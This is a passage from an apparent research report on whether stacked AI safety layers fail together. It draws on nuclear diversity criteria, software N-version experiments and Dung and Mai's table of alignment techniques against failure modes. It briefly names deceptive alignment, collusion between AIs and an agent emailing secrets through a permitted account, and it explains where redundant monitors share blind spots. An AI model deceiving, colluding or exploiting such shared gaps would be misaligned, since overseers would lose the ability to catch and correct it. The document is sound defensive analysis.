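Nuclear engineers would call an incomplete list of harms a flawed specification. According to the NRC report, only two of the seven attributes, function and signal, help against such flaws. If both safety layers follow the same incomplete list, using a different company, chip or architecture for each doesn't help. Neither does separate training data if the labelers work from that list.

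The proposed treatment borrows the nuclear practice of assuming a failure and checking what still works. The auditor assumes that the list omits one kind of harm, counts every layer that depends on the list as failed, and checks whether the remaining layers would stop that harm. A sandbox without network access still keeps data in if an agent finds an unlisted way to steal it, but there may be no layer left to stop a chatbot from giving unlisted dangerous advice.

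Two separately written lists would reduce this risk, but they would also cause more false alarms and contradictions between layers, so a company has good reasons to want one policy. It could still ask outsiders to write test cases without seeing that policy, which might expose omissions before an attacker finds them.

### Seven alignment techniques and their failure modes

Dung and Mai came closest to an audit of this kind in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (conference version, July 2026). They examined which of seven failure modes could defeat each of seven AI safety techniques. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

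Three of the techniques train a model on judgments of its behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements human judgments with those of an AI model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

The other four work differently. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal states that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger model on the combined result.

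Among the failure modes in the table's columns, deceptive alignment means that a model pretends to have the goals its developers want. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. "Yes" means that the technique can fail under that column's condition.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deceptive alignment | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Dangerous behavior outside training conditions |
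|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

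RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai trace the overlap to the fact that all three techniques adjust a model that has learned most of its abilities in pretraining, and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. When the raters or the weaker model can no longer tell good answers from bad, each technique trains on faulty judgments.

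An auditor who used the attributes would probably suspect the same three techniques. They follow nearly the same process, so they would earn little credit for design or logic. RLAIF can even work when the judging model and the model being trained start from the same parent. Representation engineering acts on a different part of the system and shares only two failure modes with RLHF. This agreement only weakly supports the attributes, because both analyses rest on expert reasoning about similar features and Dung and Mai did not measure any failures.

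The preprint's text and table also disagree in places. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but the text describes it as prone to both, since the AIs working on separate pieces of a task could deceive people or cooperate against them. Counting both would raise its failure modes from two to four. This affects Dung and Mai's recommendation of Scientist AI and iterated amplification as having the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification ties with representation engineering in the table, and has twice as many failure modes if the text is right.

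The text also lists extreme or sudden gains in ability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. According to the discussion, representation engineering is not vulnerable to dangerous generalization, although the table and the detailed analysis both indicate that it is. The overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization remains after all of these corrections, but the ranking of the alternatives is less certain.

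Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and say that neither list is exhaustive. They also left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, so their table omits most of the layers around a deployed model, such as classifiers and account enforcement. Some of their pairings may not be possible to build. They find that debate and representation engineering together would cover almost every failure mode, but whether debate fits into the usual way of training models is still an open question.

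Dung and Mai list the conditions that could cause failure and check which techniques each one affects. With the attribute method, auditors instead compare how two systems were developed and what they are made of, and infer that very different systems probably won't have the same faults. A table of failure modes shows more directly whether a listed condition affects both techniques, but if a condition is missing, two techniques can look independent when they aren't. Comparing attributes may still give some protection against a fault that nobody has thought of, although it can't identify the fault or show how likely it is.

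Two techniques with a common failure mode can still fail separately. Suppose a condition holds in 1 deployment out of 10. Two techniques each fail in half of those deployments, independently of each other, and never fail otherwise. Each fails in 5% of all deployments, and both fail in 2.5%. Multiplying 5% by 5% would predict 0.25%, a tenth of the actual rate. A "yes" in two rows of the table is therefore a reason to distrust the product of the two failure rates, but it doesn't give the joint failure rate.

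The two methods could work together. An auditor might start with a failure mode, such as early deceptive alignment, and then ask which differences between layers would help against it. A layer that takes its evidence from outside the model might help, but a new chip wouldn't.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Reactors may be the wrong model for AI. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) accept the general principles of independence, diversity and redundancy but advise against copying nuclear practice directly. Reactors come in a fairly small number of well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow a standard path from a core meltdown to the release of radioactive material. AI systems have many possible designs and many ways to fail. Engineers can also estimate how often hardware fails, but software failures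 come from flaws in the system as a whole, and their rate is much harder to estimate.

The objection about failure rates applies much less to the attributes than to the calculations that engineers borrow from hardware, because regulators devised the attributes for reactor software whose failure rates they didn't know either.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) argues more broadly for managing the risks of language models with engineering strategies that don't need probabilities. One example is the factor of safety, by which engineers build an elevator to hold much more than its expected load. This argument answers the objection that the attributes can't work without failure rates, but it doesn't show that they do work, which is hard to find out without those rates.

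The variety of AI systems is a more serious problem. A nuclear assessor checks each assumed failure against the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, but a general-purpose AI system has no such finite list. An auditor could limit the audit to one harm, such as an agent that breaks into outside computers. That would make the work manageable, but the conclusion would cover only that harm.

AI also changes quickly. Ee and colleagues contrast it with fields such as nuclear power, where engineers are slow to adopt new technology. When an AI developer replaces the model behind a classifier, it may change the lineage, the training data and the tokenizer in one step, so auditors would need to compare the attributes again after every such update.

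CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful for AI systems, but they were considering AI inside nuclear facilities, where the plant still has a limited set of possible accidents. Even there, they acknowledge that the existing standards weren't written with AI in mind, and they tell developers to look for the gaps.

Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity as a model partly because its defenders face people who look for weak points. The nuclear attributes do little to address such attackers. The NRC report lists human actions among the triggers of common-cause failures, but its examples are maintenance errors, mistaken inputs and badly timed commands. Two classifiers with separate training data might rarely miss the same ordinary request, but an attacker who can try thousands of prompts needs only one that both miss.

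## Probability models of versions built from one specification

The attribute method depends on the assumption that systems built by separate teams will fail independently, which software engineers made long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1985, two researchers at NASA used a probability model to show that such systems may not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Auditors can't use this model or its successors to calculate how often two AI safety layers fail together, but they can use them to understand what a difference between two layers has to achieve to be useful.

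The models describe versions, which are programs that separate teams write from one specification. In the simplest arrangement, two versions monitor the same plant and either one can shut it down, so the system fails on a demand only if both versions fail. Two AI safety layers that can each block a request form the same arrangement.

### Why separate teams produce coincident failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat the writing of a program as a random draw from the many programs that the same specification, methods and pool of programmers could produce. For each demand x, t(x) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Later writers call t the difficulty function. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) illustrates it with flight control software. A landing in severe wind shear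 is harder to program for than level flight in perfect weather, so more of the possible programs would fail on the landing.

Two teams that work in complete isolation make two separate draws. On a given demand x, each version fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x)². The two failures are therefore independent once the demand is known, which is a strict sense of "independent development".

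In service, though, nobody knows which demand will come next. The failure rates are averages over all demands, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(one version fails) = E[t]

P(both versions fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

E is the average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much t differs from one demand to another. The second line rearranges the definition of variance. Its first term, E[t]², is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero if every demand is equally hard. If some demands are harder than others, the variance is positive, and the two versions fail together more often than independent systems would.

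Suppose that 95% of demands are easy, with t = 0.001, and 5% are hard, with t = 0.2. Each version fails on about 1.1% of demands (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2). Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives a joint failure rate of about 0.00012, or 1 in 8,300 demands. Under the model, the joint rate is 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2², which is about 0.0020, or 1 in 500 demands, some 17 times higher.

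The hard demands cause 91% of each version's failures, so when one version fails, the demand is probably hard. The other version fails on 18% of the demands where the first fails, compared with 1.1% of all demands. It is still well worth having because it stops about 82% of the first version's failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect it to stop 99%.

Dependence between the versions' failures comes from variation in t across demands, not from how common failures are. If t were 0.2 on every demand, both versions would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

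Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware by Hughes, in which operating environments replace demands. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on that type of pump, so the other is more likely to fail too. Engineers often express this dependence as a β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, others have also failed from a common cause. Littlewood cites data for values between 0.07 and 0.4, a range that includes the 18% in the example above.

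He also questions whether the β-factor stays constant as components improve, and in the example it doesn't. If the developers eliminate every failure on easy demands, each version fails 9% less often, but both still fail together on 0.0020 of demands, so the β-factor rises from 18% to 20%. If they instead halve t on the hard demands, each version fails 46% less often and joint failures drop by three-quarters. A developer who tracks only each layer's overall miss rate could easily work on the easy demands when the hard ones matter more.

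Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how often a majority vote of several versions would fail. They assumed a population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Under these assumptions, five versions voting fail about 100 times less often than one version, but they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

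Voting can even make a system worse. If 60% of possible programs fail on some demand, the probability of failure is 0.6 for one program, 0.65 for a majority vote of three, and 0.68 for a majority vote of five. The same would happen with a majority vote of language-model judges on any request that most such models misjudge. Layers that can each block a request on their own avoid this problem, but every added layer brings more false alarms.

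### When the development processes differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. A manager might require the two teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, and each process would then have its own difficulty function:

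P(both versions fail) = E[tA × tB] = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when demands that are hard for process A also tend to be hard for process B. It is negative when A's hard demands tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

If each process in the earlier example still has t = 0.2 on 5% of demands, but the two sets of demands don't overlap, each version still fails on 1.1% of demands. Both fail together on about 0.002% of demands, nearly a hundred times less often than when the hard demands coincide. The table adds two cases in between.

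| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0020 | 17 times higher |
| Half | 0.0010 | 8 times higher |
| One in twenty | 0.00012 | The same |
| None | 0.00002 | 6 times lower |

The break-even point is one in twenty because 5% of all demands are hard for B. If A's difficulties had no bearing on B's, 5% of A's hard demands would also be hard for B. Two processes must therefore differ on nineteen out of twenty hard demands just to reach independence. Differing on half of them cuts the joint failure rate only by half.

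Negative covariance may never be useful in practice. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report one case, in data from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs. They call the case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

It is safer to rely on the weaker result that a mixed pair's joint failure rate is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair from A and a pair from B. This follows because (tA − tB)² can't be negative. If those two rates are equal, a mixed pair is, on average, no more likely to fail together than a pair from either process.

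If one process is worse, mixing the two can make a pair of versions more likely to fail together. Suppose that process B fails with probability 0.25 on the demands that are hard for A, and with probability 0.6 on another 5% of demands that A handles well. B fails mostly on different demands from A, but a mixed pair fails together on about 0.0025 of demands, compared with 0.0020 for two versions from A. An AI developer who adds a weak classifier for variety could make the same mistake. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a pair from two mediocre processes with very different weaknesses can also fail together less often than a pair from the best process.

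Littlewood and Miller come closest to a theoretical defense of the nuclear attributes. They treat a development process as a series of decisions and show that different decisions make different behavior likely in the resulting versions. An auditor who compares attributes is also comparing decisions. But the result doesn't show how much any particular decision matters, so it supports having a list of attributes without justifying their numerical weights.

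The model also explains why some attributes count for so little. A difference between two layers reduces joint failures only if it makes the hard demands easier or makes different demands hard for each layer, which a change of chips rarely does. The same condition applies to functional diversity, which the nuclear method uses to protect against flawed specifications. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers favor functional diversity because different sensors and actuators tend not to fail together, but this does not guarantee protection against design faults in the processing behind them.

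### AI models as versions of one program

Applying these models to AI is a further extrapolation, supported by analogy rather than measurement. A developer's corpus, training method and behavior policy together correspond to the specification and the programming methods. Each training run is a draw from the models that this combination could produce. For a request x, t(x) is the proportion of those models that would handle x wrongly.

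Under this analogy, whatever developers have in common tends to make the same requests hard for all their models. If the public web contains little text in some language, every model that learned mainly from the web will probably be worse at spotting a dangerous request in that language. If several companies train refusals mostly on short, direct questions, all their models may struggle to detect a harmful project spread over fifty innocent-looking messages. Shared policies can have the same effect. If two companies both allow general education about a pathogen but forbid practical instructions, both companies' models would struggle with the questions that fall in between.

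Software teams have a milder version of this problem. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) observe that perfect isolation is unlikely because developers often have a similar education and use the same reference books. Two language models may have been trained on many of the same billions of pages, and they have no other source of knowledge.

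An experiment with a self-driving golf cart suggests how training data can make a demand hard. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a laboratory test in which a panel with a picture of the back of a car stood in front of the cart. The picture had a lot of white space around it, and the object detector often labeled the panel a "bed". The team thought the most likely explanation was that the detector had been trained on images with a different context. If so, another company's detector trained on the same images would probably also have trouble with the panel.

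The cart also had a laser sensor, partly to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the laser sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance badly, so the team had to move the obstacle. The two sensors would score high on signal diversity because they work on different physical principles, yet both had trouble in the same place. This was a single prototype in a cramped room, so we can't tell from it how common such overlaps are, but it does show why an auditor should test the second layer on cases where the first fails.

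Some pairs of AI layers should have very different difficulty functions. For example, the arguments that can fool a language-model judge don't affect a permission limit. The judge might easily detect something the limit can't stop, such as an agent emailing a secret through an account it is allowed to use. This pair is probably closer to the bottom row of the table than two judges from different companies are, but only where both layers can act. On a request for dangerous information, a limit on the agent's tools has t = 1, so the pair is only as good as the judge alone.

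### Wrong requirements and hard requirements

Coincident failures can come from a requirement that is wrong or from one that is hard to meet, and the remedies differ. When a requirement is correct but hard, some teams fail to meet it. The failure probability t(x) is then between 0 and 1, so another attempt may succeed, and the demand may be easy for a different process. When the requirement is wrong, t(x) = 1 for every process that starts from the specification, so a second version built from it also fails on that demand.

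Even a few wrong requirements can cancel much of the benefit of diversity. In the best case in the table, the two processes have no hard demands in common. If the specification is then wrong for 1 demand in 1,000, each version's failure rate rises only from 1.1% to 1.2%, but the joint failure rate rises from about 0.00002 to about 0.00102, nearly fifty times higher. Almost all of these joint failures come from the specification, so making the teams more different would not remove them.

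For AI, a behavior policy that omits a dangerous use is a wrong requirement. A policy that forbids instructions for making a poison is hard to apply when the user disguises the request as a puzzle about reaction steps. A second model that learned from different examples might detect the disguised request.

Testing is also much better at revealing requirements that are hard to meet than requirements that are wrong. Littlewood and colleagues note that deciding whether a program has failed usually takes a sufficiently complete specification of what it should do. Testers who score a model's answers against the developer's policy will mark an answer about the omitted use as correct. The layers will then seem to handle requests on which they all fail, and measurements of joint failure won't show the problem.

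### Where the comparison breaks down

These probability models assume that all software teams receive the same specification, whereas AI developers' training corpora and policies overlap only in part. Two companies' AI models therefore belong somewhere in the middle of the table, and nobody can tell where from their training recipes. Two AI models from the same company that differ only in random seed belong much closer to the top row.

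AI models also learn their behavior from data, while programmers write a program's logic. A program rarely does the right thing where its specification is wrong, but an AI model may refuse a harmful request that its policy never mentions, because it learned a general sense of harm from its training data. Wrong requirements are therefore somewhat less damaging for AI than the probability model implies. However, a judge that relies on the same general sense of harm may have the same gaps as the model it checks.

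Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that versions are drawn separately, so it doesn't cover the case where a developer trains one model on another's answers. Suppose a teacher model has a 0.2 chance of learning the wrong response to some request, and two other models copy it exactly. Both copies then fail on that request with probability 0.2, whereas two separately developed models with the same 0.2 chance would both fail with probability 0.04. The Eckhardt and Lee formula can therefore underestimate joint failures for models with a common ancestor.

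Dependence between developers can also be useful. Salako and Strigini extend the older models to teams that aren't isolated and find that complete isolation isn't always best. If a manager corrects an error in the specification and tells both teams, the versions become more alike, but the correction removes a likely cause of faults in both. AI companies face a similar choice when one of them discovers a new attack. Sharing it makes their defenses more alike but probably improves them all. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in debugging, where testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce their diversity.

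Salako and Strigini also find that deliberately creating negative dependence between two developments can improve the system's expected reliability. This should be easier with AI than with ordinary software. A developer could collect the attacks that get past one classifier and train the next one mainly on those, so that the two layers have different hard demands. The developer would still have to test the two together, because the second classifier may be worse at everything else.

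The biggest practical difference is that AI models fail far more often than reactor software. The original target for the primary protection software at Sizewell was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. To be 99% confident of meeting that target, testers need about 46,000 consecutive demands without a failure. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. The gap is very large, although the two figures don't measure the same thing because those tests are much harsher than ordinary use.

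Frequent failures make dependence easier to measure. If two layers fail together on 1 request in 500, a test of 10,000 requests should turn up about 20 joint failures. Frequent failures also limit how far the product rule, which assumes independence, can underestimate the joint failure rate. Two layers can't fail together more often than either fails alone, so if each misses 8.5% of attempts, the true joint rate is at most about 12 times the product. If each misses 1 in 10,000, the true joint rate could be up to 10,000 times the product.

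### Averages and actual pairs

All these formulas describe averages over the versions a process could have produced. An auditor has one actual pair, which may be much better or worse than average.

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with four possible programs and five demands, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On average, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on only 0.0034%. But hardly any pair is close to the average. A random pair has a 42% chance of never failing together and a 36% chance of failing on exactly the same 0.85% of demands, in which case the second program adds nothing. The development process is identical in every case, so an auditor who looked only at attributes couldn't tell the pairs apart.

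If two versions never fail together in testing, that doesn't prove that their development process produces independent versions. Eckhardt and Lee compare that conclusion to declaring a coin biased after two tosses both land heads.

Nobody can observe t(x) directly either. To estimate it for even one demand, a researcher would need to build many versions by the same process and count how many fail. Littlewood and colleagues consider this impractical for a new software project. Developers are also unlikely to train a hundred frontier models for this purpose, but the approach might be feasible for the smallest AI layers. A developer could train a hundred activation probes on different samples of the same data and run them all on the same requests.

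The averages also depend on the mix of demands. If the share of hard demands in the first example rises from 5% to 10%, the joint failure rate doubles, even though neither version has changed. A pair of safety layers that performed well in an English-language product could do worse after a launch in twenty more countries. Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose their demands, while the formulas assume that demands arrive at random.

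An auditor can still use the model without knowing t(x) for each demand. Littlewood and colleagues suggest dividing the demands into classes, testing each version within each class, and adding up the results:

sum over classes of P(class) × P(A fails in that class) × P(B fails in that class)

In the first example, an auditor would get the correct answer, 0.0020, by separating the easy and hard demands, but 0.00012 by pooling them. For AI, the classes of demand might be languages, topics and types of attack.

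This method usually underestimates the joint failure rate, because requests within a class also vary in difficulty, and those that are hardest for one layer will often be hard for the other. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator treat the sum as the lowest joint failure rate an owner may claim for the pair, unless direct tests of the two versions together support a lower one.

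## Experiments with independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why programs written by separate teams might fail together, but not how often they do in practice. The frequency matters for N-version programming, in which a computer runs several separately written versions at once and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and Swedish railway signaling already relied on pairs of separately written programs.

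### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could use any reference books.

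A finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

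The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures per million tests.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, and on two inputs, eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The standard deviation would have been about 11, so the actual count was about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which required a difference of 2.33 standard deviations.

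Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

### Why separate people made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. In one shared fault, four students compared the cosines of angles, although the specification asked for comparisons of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so two different angles there can round to the same cosine.

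Another shared fault came from a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two are 0 degrees apart if they are on the same side and 180 degrees apart if on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

The researchers blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They thought the specification was sound because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. So these requirements were hard to meet rather than wrong. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were difficult, as we would expect if the difficulty function had a few high peaks.

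Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests. Seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs also caused failures on the same inputs. An auditor who only compared two systems' known defects could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often they fail together.

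### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment hadn't tested their method properly. They criticized its "classroom programmers", small scale, specification and 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first results appeared.

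They agreed that using students was a limitation, but pointed out that the UCLA experiments had used students too. Among their own participants, a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that made his program fail together with that of a student with no professional experience. This one case can't show how a team of professionals would have done.

The critics also noted that the specification was six pages long and could be programmed in 327 lines, while a later UCLA experiment had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. They added that the UCLA specification was longer because it described the algorithms and data structures in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

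The 200 test cases were only an entry requirement for the experiment, and the students had already tested their own programs. More testing might not have helped much. In a separate study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures. One possible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

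The UCLA team found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance, and presented this as a different result. But the team didn't report how often its programs failed together, so we can't tell from this count whether the programs were independent.

The best answer to the critics was a replication led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs using a method closely related to UCLA's. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the experiment.

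The critics were probably right that the development process matters, though. Lyu, one of the original critics, worked with Cai and Vouk on a 2005 experiment in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures drastically reduced coincident failures, according to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026).

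### What a second version is still worth

Voting reduced failures in both experiments, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work. In their experiment, three programs voting together failed about 4 times in 100,000, compared with about 70 times in 100,000 for a single program. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from about 60 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. These gains are large, but they would have been much larger if the programs had failed independently. Based on Knight and Leveson's 1986 failure counts, three independent programs voting together would have failed only about once in a million tests.

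By the same counts, both programs in a pair failed on an average of about 13 tests in a million, about 36 times as many as if their failures had been independent. If either program could prevent the harm, as with two AI safety layers, the second would still have caught about 98% of the first one's failures.

Whether that is enough depends on the reliability target. US aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

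### Programs from a contest website

Twenty-seven programs are too few to show how dependence changes with quality. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) studied 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems, all submitted by people around the world to a website that marks programs automatically. The first problem uses sequences that start with a whole number. If a number is even, it is halved to give the next one, and if it is odd, it is tripled and one is added, until the sequence reaches 1. The program must find the longest sequence that starts from a number in a given range.

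In his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) reports that, for reliable programs, pairing two versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but as the programs improved, their remaining faults became more correlated. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this increase in correlation when developers remove the easy failures first.

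The extra gains from mixing C, C++ and Pascal were mostly small, which fits the NRC's decision to rank programming languages last among its logic criteria. Pascal programmers did make almost no mistakes in one common kind of loop that C and C++ programmers got wrong in many ways.

Van der Meulen also tested run-time checks, which are short tests a program runs on its own results, such as whether an answer is plausible. They caught fewer failures than a second version did, and whether a check matched the programmers' faults was fairly random. But the checks worked as well on reliable programs as on unreliable ones. This is weak evidence for pairing a complex AI layer with a simple rule, because the rule may keep its value as the complex layer improves.

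The website's users were about 22 years old on average, worked without supervision and wrote short programs. Some evidence from commercial software suggests that the benefit isn't limited to small exercises. The thesis describes how Ilir Gashi examined bug reports for four database products from different suppliers. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. However, bug reports only cover failures that somebody noticed.

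### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents used 23 models and wrote one program per model in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random tests.

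| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million tests, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

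The agents' programs were better individually, but their voting groups of three failed about three times as often as the students' groups. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reference programs and random inputs. The likely reason for the higher failure rate is that many of the agents' programs failed on the same tests. Of the 210 pairs in which both of the agents' programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same tests, which is possible only if 16 of the 21 faulty programs had identical failures. The count of 429 does not show this because it includes a test once whether two programs or sixteen failed on it.

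The main cause was a mistake in two of the 15 conditions, which require the program to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than necessary, so the program can wrongly reject points that fit within the given radius. The formula for a circle through three points is familiar and looks right, which may be why so many models used it.

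Some Gemini programs failed because of an ambiguity about how to measure angles. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers after rounding, much like the cosine comparison that four students had used 40 years earlier.

To see whether mixing agents or languages helped, Ron and colleagues compared the failures of each pair of programs. The table covers the 210 pairs in which both programs failed. The figures in the same-language row are the totals minus their published counts for different languages.

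| Pairs of programs | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same tests | No positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 65% | 12% |
| Different agents | 158 | 55% | 32% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% | 27% |

Two faulty programs were more likely to have unrelated failures if different agents wrote them, but more than half of the pairs from different agents still failed on exactly the same tests. Changing the language had little effect. Different agents usually ran models from different developers, but OpenCode ran some of Google's Gemma models, and Google also makes Gemini.

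Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. More acceptance testing might also have caught the bad program.

### Many models and several kinds of diversity

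Almeida and colleagues tried more ways of making programs differ. They asked 14 language models, five commercial and nine open-weight, to solve three problems from the contest website in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They compared the results with programs that people had submitted before language models were in common use.

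The models' programs also failed together more often than independence predicts. On the problem about halving and tripling numbers, the researchers selected programs that failed on average once in 10,000 tests. Pairing two human-written programs made failures 168 times rarer, and pairing two model-written programs made them about 3,300 times rarer. Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one reduced failures the most, making them about 6,300 times rarer. If the programs failed independently, pairing would make failures 10,000 times rarer.

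The results varied between problems. On another problem, about factorials, human pairs did better than model pairs at the reliability level the researchers compared. When they included all the models' valid programs for that problem, however unreliable, pairing two of them reduced failures by a factor of only about 1.15. Nearly every test had a high failure rate across the models' programs, perhaps because they didn't format the output as required. People had much less trouble with it. A higher temperature made model pairs more diverse on the other two problems but produced fewer working programs.

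Mixing languages seemed to help the models more than it helped people. For programs that failed about once in 20,000 tests, pairing C++ with Java reduced failures by a factor of more than 44,000, which is more than independent failures would give. But Almeida and colleagues warn that their largest factors may be inflated, because a single type of fault can dominate when few faulty programs are left. In one case, they calculated a factor of 2.9 million for pairs that combined a human program with one from an open-weight model, although almost all the reliability came from the human program.

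The study doesn't separate out pairs of models from different developers, so we can't tell from it how much using different developers helps. The models' training data may also have included solutions to these old contest problems, which could make their programs look better, and more alike, than they would on a new problem.

### From programs to safety layers

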